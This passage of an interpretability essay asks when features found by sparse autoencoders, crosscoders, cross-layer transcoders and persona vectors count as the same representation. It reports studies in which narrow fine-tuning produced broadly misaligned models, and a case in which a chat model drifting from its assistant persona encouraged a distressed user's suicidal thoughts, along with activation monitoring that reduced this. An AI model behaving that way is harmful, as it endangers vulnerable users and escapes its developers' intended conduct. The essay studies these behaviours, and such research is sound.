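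A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed a difference the researchers hadn't expected. A latent reserved for the OpenAI model controls its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers increased the latent's activity, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also found a latent for Communist Party alignment in the DeepSeek model and count this as a replication. But DeepSeek made that model by further training a version of Qwen3-8B, so the two findings could concern the same inherited direction. The descent test does apply here, and comparing the two directions would be an obvious next step.

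Most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates and then checking them in other ways.

### Different models or different dictionaries?

A feature may also appear in one model's dictionary and not in another's because of how the dictionaries were trained. The simplest way to measure this effect is to train two dictionaries on the same model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did so in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), changing only the *seed*, the random numbers from which training starts. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest latents depended on the seed more than those with an L1 penalty.

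The size of a dictionary also affects which latents it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same model. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so they held information the smaller SAE had missed. Others could only replace latents that were already there. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the directions in an SAE's dictionary, to test whether those latents were combinations of simpler ones. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger dictionary can therefore be more complete without being any closer to a list of basic units.

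The latents found by the crosscoders for Llama and Qwen vary with the random seed and the share of exclusive latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the version with 5% exclusive latents three times with different seeds. The broad latent for Communist Party alignment appeared in all three runs. The broad latent for American exceptionalism appeared in only two, as did the narrower latents for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and China's lending to poorer countries. With 1% or 3% exclusive latents, the crosscoder found both broad latents but missed some of the narrower ones.

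Reconstruction quality is not enough to decide which dictionary to trust. The ordinary crosscoder and the variant each explained 81.7% of the variance, and their latents scored equally well on an automated measure of interpretability. Yet the ordinary crosscoder contained only a single, less exclusive version of the Communist Party latent. The models were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the choice of crosscoder.

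We can estimate how misleading this could be with separate dictionaries. Suppose two models both have a certain feature, and that a dictionary finds it in two runs out of three. If a researcher trains one dictionary on each model, the chance that exactly one of them contains the feature is

$$2 \times \frac23 \times \frac13 = \frac49$$

So 44% of the time she would report a difference between the models that doesn't exist. With three dictionaries for each model, the chance that all three miss the feature in a given model falls to $1/27$, or about 4%, if the runs are independent. A crosscoder avoids this mistake by using one dictionary for both models, but it can still miss the feature or put it in the wrong set.

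The same reasoning applies to overall counts. Suppose two SAEs trained on Llama share 30% of their latents, and an SAE trained on Llama shares 25% with one trained on Qwen. Almost all of the mismatch between the models would also appear between two dictionaries trained on Llama alone, so it doesn't show that three quarters of Llama's features are missing from Qwen. A comparison between models needs the overlap between dictionaries of the same model as a baseline, measured with the same matching method and dictionary size. Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty when they try to find the same pattern of activity again, as Mace describes.

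Dictionaries can also make models look more similar than they are. McCann's SAEs matched closely, which may overstate the models' similarity if the SAEs started from the same random numbers. Using different seeds for the two models' dictionaries would remove that source of agreement.

These problems affect some claims based on dictionaries more than others. If a researcher steers Qwen with a direction found by a crosscoder, the effect doesn't depend on whether another dictionary would have found the same direction. Claims that a model *lacks* a feature are much weaker, because a feature missing from a dictionary may still be in the model.

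Claims about how many features there are need a separate test. A small dictionary might have one latent for Chinese political narratives where a larger one has separate latents for Taiwan and Hong Kong. The two narrower latents correspond to two vehicles only if Qwen's later layers treat their directions differently. There is some evidence that they do, since steering with each one on an ordinary prompt made Qwen produce text in line with the corresponding narrative. Other latents, such as one for the Falun Gong movement, were easy to interpret, but steering with them had no consistent effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that these reflect only parts of broader features. If so, it would be a mistake to count them as further vehicles in Qwen.

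## What common interpretability claims assume about sameness

Interpretability researchers report that a circuit has three steps, that a direction is a model's "evil" persona, that fine-tuning switched on an existing feature, or that one model uses more features than another. Each claim depends on a decision about which internal states count as the same representation, and researchers have tested some of these decisions much better than others.

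### A circuit has so many steps

A *circuit* is a set of features that activate one another on the way to a model's output. To count a circuit's steps, a researcher must decide whether a feature at layer 9 is a feature from layer 8 carried forward or a new one that the model computed from it.

Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which counting a feature once across layers, rather than once per layer, reduces the number of features from 13 to 3. Features 1 and 2 are each present at five successive layers. Partway through, feed-forward blocks combine them into feature 3, which is present at three layers. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, while an ideal crosscoder would find three. Most of the arrows between the 13 features would only show that a feature causes itself one layer later.

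Merging features allows what Lindsey and colleagues call a "hop back". Suppose feature $j$ starts at layer 1 and has decoder vectors for every later layer, and feature $i$ at layer 10 responds to $j$'s vector there. The researcher attributes $i$'s activity directly to $j$ at layer 1, without tracing the layers in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this explanation probably differs from the actual causal process in the model.

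A model might detect French at layer 1 from the spelling and detect it again at layer 6 from earlier sentences. If the two detections always agree, a single latent can represent both. Tracing that latent back to layer 1 would attribute all of the later state's effects to the earlier one, even though deleting the layer-1 state might change nothing.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, put the idea into practice with a *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT. An ordinary transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so it can take the block's place. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream $x^l$ at one layer and helps to predict the output $y^l$ of that layer's block and of every later block:

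$$a^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^l_{enc}\,x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{dec}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The researchers then fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values for one prompt and draw an *attribution graph*, whose arrows show how much each active feature contributes to the others. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

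On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merged into features at layer 1. Features that only strengthen the same vector could reasonably count as one representational vehicle. The residual stream grows with depth and each block rescales it, so a vector written only once has less and less effect, and the model has to keep adding to it.

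But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature strengthened each other. The CLT graph omitted this loop. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model contains the loop, the CLT has misdescribed its mechanism. A Copenhagen state that depends on a Denmark state does more than carry the original signal forward.

The researchers tested their graphs by deleting features one at a time and measuring the effect on later features. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.72. However, the procedure fixes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in the layers where they intervene. They point out that this nearly guarantees that the graph's direct arrows will hold, so only effects further along are informative. If the cross-layer transcoder had skipped a step within those layers,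 that step could not respond to the deletion, so the experiment is weak evidence about the number of steps.

### Why a transcoder might skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, argues that the training objective rewards CLTs for skipping steps. It uses a tiny hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$ is 1 if $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, and 0 otherwise. One neuron in the second layer computes

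$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

from the four results, which is positive only if both pairs differ.

The network therefore needs two steps, and removing the second-layer neuron makes it fail. But a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table from the inputs to both outputs. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the two steps.

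Olah (2025) suggests in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder's mechanism can't differ much from the model's if the transcoder has to match the model after every layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in this example matches the network after every layer, but its mechanism is still wrong because it computes the second result from the original inputs instead of from the first result.

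The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and penalise its length. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers has a joint length of

$$\sqrt{1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt N$$

If a feature has length 1 in each of nine layers, its length as a single vector across those layers is 3, while nine separate features of length 1 would have a total length of 9. The crosscoder loss that Lindsey and colleagues used adds the per-layer lengths instead, so it penalizes one feature spanning nine layers as much as nine separate features.

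Real models provide suggestive evidence. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, but per-layer transcoders trained together showed no such imbalance. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new lists and none of 20 control texts. Steering with these features changed "sell" to "selling". The CLT had no corresponding features, so its graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

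The researchers accept that Gemma may have memorised the licence, in which case the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would be right. A lookup table is also much easier to build for 16 inputs than for ordinary text. The researchers had proposed adding the decoder lengths separately. One reader tried this in a CLT for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found a less lopsided pattern in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their CLT had the most active features at layer 16, with 14.4 per text token. Layer 3 still had 13.8, even though early layers are easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues think this is because of how easily features can write to later layers. The incentive therefore seems real, but it doesn't push everything into the first layer. We also can't tell from the number of active features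 at each layer whether the CLT skipped a step.

We also can't settle the dispute over the licence by trusting the per-layer transcoders. Olah trained a transcoder on a network that computes absolute values, with one data point repeated many times in the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the network does not treat that point differently from others. Olah removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, but only in this toy problem.

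A better test for Gemma would block what one layer passes to the next. The prediction should still hold if the later layer only strengthens a feature, but fail if that layer transforms an intermediate result.

### Several features in one box

Attribution graphs are still hard to read after merging, so Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand into *supernodes*. In one prompt, a model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features affect the same later features, so they group the three into one supernode.

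The three features count as the same for a particular purpose, because they play the same role in this prompt. They could play different roles in another prompt, such as one about digital cameras. Ameisen and colleagues grouped some features by when they are active and others by their effects, and found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. One box about Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

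Researchers usually test a supernode, a group of features drawn as one box in a diagram, by reversing the activations of all its features together. This can show that the group matters, but not that its members are interchangeable. To test interchangeability, a researcher could switch off one feature in a "Digital" supernode and increase another by enough to replace its contribution. If later features responded as before, the two would count as the same representation on that prompt. Without such a test, a diagram with five boxes shows five groups that the researchers found useful, and the model may not have five corresponding parts.

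### One direction is a trait or a persona

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) reports directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) describes the method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait or its opposite, and another model discards replies that are incoherent or don't fit the prompt. The researchers then average the residual stream at one layer over all the text tokens of each remaining reply. As is usual for a steering vector, they subtract the mean for the opposite from the mean for the trait.

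The "evil vector" is specific to one model, one layer and one pair of prompts, and is averaged over many token positions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* uses the same method for 53 traits, with a separate vector for each layer.

Averaging activations across a reply can combine several representations into one vector. Suppose a model represents insults along $u$ and plans to cause harm along a perpendicular direction $w$, at different positions in a reply. If both are equally common and equally strong, the average points along $u + w$, even if the model never has both active at once. Adding $u + w$ at every position could still make the model's replies evil in both ways. Successful steering therefore shows that the vector contains something that produces the trait, but not that the model represents the trait along a single direction.

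Results from Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this could happen in practice. The researchers tried several ways of eliciting each persona. Every method produced a vector that could steer the model, but different methods brought out different aspects of the persona.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) compares persona vectors across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that the vectors change direction sharply at particular layers. The models' states on general text didn't change sharply at the same layers, so the changes seem to be specific to the persona. A researcher who refers to "the" evil vector should therefore say which layer she means, or show that the model turns one layer's vector into the next layer's.

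Moskvoretskii and colleagues also followed the vectors through the training of OLMo-3 7B, using one fixed layer, either 16 or 20, for each persona. Vectors taken 0.22% of the way through pretraining could steer the finished chat model, and the researchers conclude that the same direction persists throughout. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees.

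The steering could work entirely through the part that the two vectors share. If $v_0$ is an early unit vector and $v_1$ the final one, then

$$v_0 = 0.3\,v_1 + 0.95\,r$$

where $r$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v_1$. Adding $v_0$ adds some of $v_1$ as well. Vectors from later in training had stronger effects, as this explanation predicts. Steering with $r$ alone would show whether the early vector contained anything else that still produces the trait. The existing results support a line of descent and a partly shared effect, but "the same direction" overstates them.

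### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction that measures how far a chat model has moved from its usual assistant character. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answered the same 240 questions in each role, with five prompts per role. The researchers averaged the activations over each role's replies, mostly at the middle layer, and found the direction along which these averages varied most.

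In all three models, this direction had fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer or consultant at the other. The default assistant's average lay close to the reviewer and consultant end. Lu and colleagues then defined the *assistant axis* at every layer as the default assistant's average minus the average over the fully played roles. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the earlier direction was above 0.71 in each model.

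The three models' directions can't be compared by cosine similarity, because separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. The study instead measured how closely each role's vector aligned with the direction in its own model, then correlated those values between models. The correlations for the main direction were all above 0.92. For the direction of second-greatest variation, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of the others.

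This is close to a same-firing test, but with roles in place of texts. Like Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of colour networks, it doesn't require matching axes. It shows that the models arrange roles in much the same order. A researcher could test effects between models by translating Llama's axis into Qwen's frame and steering Qwen with it. Lu and colleagues instead steered each model along its own axis, at a middle layer and every token position. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities. With a stronger push, replies often became mystical or theatrical, but the balance between these effects varied by model.

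The axis also seems to exist before chat training. When Lu and colleagues ran replies from the chat version of Gemma through the base model, its main directions were nearly identical to the chat model's. But both models were reading the same text, so part of the agreement may come from the replies and not from how the base model would play a role itself. Steering base models along the axis is more informative. It mainly encouraged helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, and discouraged spiritual ones. This is evidence that chat training reused an existing direction, but what that direction represents probably changed, since a base model has no default assistant to represent.

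Lu and colleagues also use the axis to monitor conversations. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama's activations drifted away from the assistant end, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range along the axis reduced the harmful behaviour.

A monitor of this kind assumes that the axis keeps its meaning over a long conversation. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found are a reason to check this assumption. The intervention is good evidence that it holds here, because the axis still had its expected effect late in the conversation. Researchers would need to test it again for other topics and other kinds of drift.

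### Fine-tuning switched on a feature that was already there

Training a language model on narrow examples such as insecure code can lead to broadly bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. A popular explanation is that the model already had a feature for malicious characters and the training switched it on. This requires the feature in the original model to be the same as the one in the fine-tuned model, even though it is now active on different texts. The same-firing test would therefore wrongly count them as different.

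Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested the explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They ran the same SAE on GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning, looked for latents that had become more active, and steered with them. In ordinary text, one of these, the "toxic persona" latent, is active on the words of morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the original model give misaligned answers, and reducing it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

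The direction is the same by construction, since both versions share one SAE. Steering tests whether it also has the same effect in each version. The latent is active on ordinary text too, which matters because steering can work along a direction that a model never uses. Together, these results are good evidence that the original model had this feature. They don't rule out that the training created other features, since an SAE can only detect changes in its own latents.

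In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a direction from a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by subtracting its average activations on good answers from those on bad ones. Removing this direction from other versions trained on different harmful data greatly reduced their misalignment too.

This tests whether a direction has the same effect in different models fine-tuned from the same chat model. The fine-tuned models could share the direction because they inherited it from the original, or because similar training created it in each. Adding the direction to the original chat model also made it misaligned, which favours inheritance. But the direction is a difference between averages, which can combine several features, so this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's for one particular feature.

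"Switched on" also suggests that the later layers still respond to the feature as they did before. A researcher could check this the same way she would check for drift, by passing the fine-tuned model's state at the feature's layer to the original model's remaining layers. If the answers became harmless, the training must also have changed how later layers use the state.

Comparing whole states is much less useful. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares a model that researchers had prompted to show a personality with one that they had fine-tuned to show it. The cosine between the two models' states stayed above 0.90 at every layer, which the paper takes as strong alignment between prompted and trained traits. But suppose the two states are $m + p$ and $m + q$, where $m$ is a shared part of length 1, and $p$ and $q$ are changes of length 0.3 that are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other. Then

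$$\cos(m+p,\; m+q) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.92$$

even though prompting and training changed the state in completely different directions. The researchers could subtract the unprompted original model's state from both before comparing them.

### A model has so many features

A count of features depends first on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLTs had an average of 88 features active per text token in a small 18-layer model and 235 in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. This difference doesn't by itself show that Haiku represents more things at once, because its dictionary was three times as large and the researchers had aimed for numbers in the low hundreds to get readable graphs. Zhuo and colleagues fixed the number at 360 in one CLT, and another that they trained on the same model ended up with 452.

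Total feature counts have similar problems. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each layer's dictionary can separately learn a feature that persists across layers, so adding up the dictionaries counts that feature many times. Larger dictionaries also tend to divide features more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features active on these prompts were less general in larger cross-layer transcoders.

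Even with a perfect dictionary, we would need to know what the number of vehicles, the internal states that carry a content, could explain. In 2011 the philosopher Robert Rupert proposed that the mind is "massively representational". On his view, it has many vehicles for the same content, and their number helps to explain behaviour. One of his examples is a brain area that responds to faces. If people see a face with one eye and an image that cancels its colours with the other, they report only a uniform field of colour. The area is still active, but less than when they consciously see the face. Rupert suggests that the more face representations are active there, the more likely someone is to report a face.

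In *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation*, Drayson presents a dilemma for explaining behaviour by the number of states involved. If the states have different causal roles, those roles explain the behaviour and the number adds nothing to the explanation. If only the number matters, we could replace any of the states with another without changing the result. The states then all have the same effect in the system, which on Drayson's account makes them realizers of one vehicle.

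Another of Rupert's examples illustrates the first half of the dilemma. People judge a touch on the arm faster and more accurately if they can also see the arm. Rupert attributes this improvement to the additional representation. Drayson replies that the visual representation helps because of what it does. If only the number of representations mattered, adding a representation of a sound should help just as much, and it probably wouldn't.

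The same dilemma applies to a report that 40 refusal latents are active on one prompt and 10 on another. Suppose they all add nearly the same vector $d$, so that together they contribute

$$\sum_i a_i d = \Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\, d$$

If several latents add the same vector, ten with an activation of 4 have exactly the same effect as forty with an activation of 1. Only the total activation matters, so it is better to describe the latents as one vehicle that is active to a greater or lesser degree. If they add different vectors, we have to ask what each one does.

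The best reply on Rupert's behalf is that states can be interchangeable for one process and distinct for another. Jurors are different people, but a majority verdict depends only on how many vote each way. Similarly, the acronym depends only on how much the three "Digital" features together raise the probability of D, while other parts of the model may distinguish between them. They could therefore be three vehicles in the model as a whole, even though their number, or their total activity, explains what happens in this prompt.

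Drayson could answer that the explanation then depends on what the features share, so it doesn't treat them *as* distinct vehicles. I think that is right, but counting the features can still be useful. A researcher can say that 40 features push a model towards refusal if she names the later process that responds to them and shows that each one contributes. The number explains the refusal only if the contributions are roughly equal, and if they aren't, she should report their sum instead.

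Drayson also suggests that Rupert could reply that representations outside conscious thought may never give rise to cases like Lois Lane's, where two states have the same content but different roles. If so, we could sort these representations by content alone and count token states without appealing to vehicles. This would suit a claim such as "the French feature is active at 40 token positions". It is less suitable for counting different features in a language model, because two copies of a value can have the same content but affect different later components.

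Deleting features individually won't produce a reliable count either. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that deleting a single CLT feature usually has no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy. But a feature with no effect might be one of several that realize the same vehicle, or it might be irrelevant to the task. To find out which, a researcher has to delete similar features together and see whether the behaviour changes.

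### The claims side by side

| Claim | Sameness it needs | Have researchers tested it? | What fails without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A circuit has so many steps | Merged states are one signal that the model carries forward | Partly; the usual intervention can't detect steps skipped within its own layers | The graph may leave out a real computation | Weak for exact counts |
| Several features form one supernode | The features are interchangeable on this prompt | As a group, but rarely one against another | The number of boxes reflects the researchers' grouping | Useful for one prompt |
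| One direction is a trait | One vehicle across token positions, and across layers if the claim covers them | Steering shows an effect, but the vector may be a mixture | Removing the vector may leave part of the trait | Good for control, weak for a single vehicle |
| Different chat models share an assistant axis | The direction has the same role in each model | The order of roles matches closely; nobody has translated the axis from one model to another | A result about one model's axis may not apply to another's | Good for similar organisation |
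| Fine-tuning switched on an existing feature | The same vehicle before and after training, with new triggers | Yes, by steering both versions | The training may have built a new mechanism | Good for OpenAI's latent, but it may not be the whole cause |
| One model has more features, or more of them active | A shared standard for what counts as one feature | Rarely; the dictionary's settings affect the number | The difference may come from the dictionaries | Weak |
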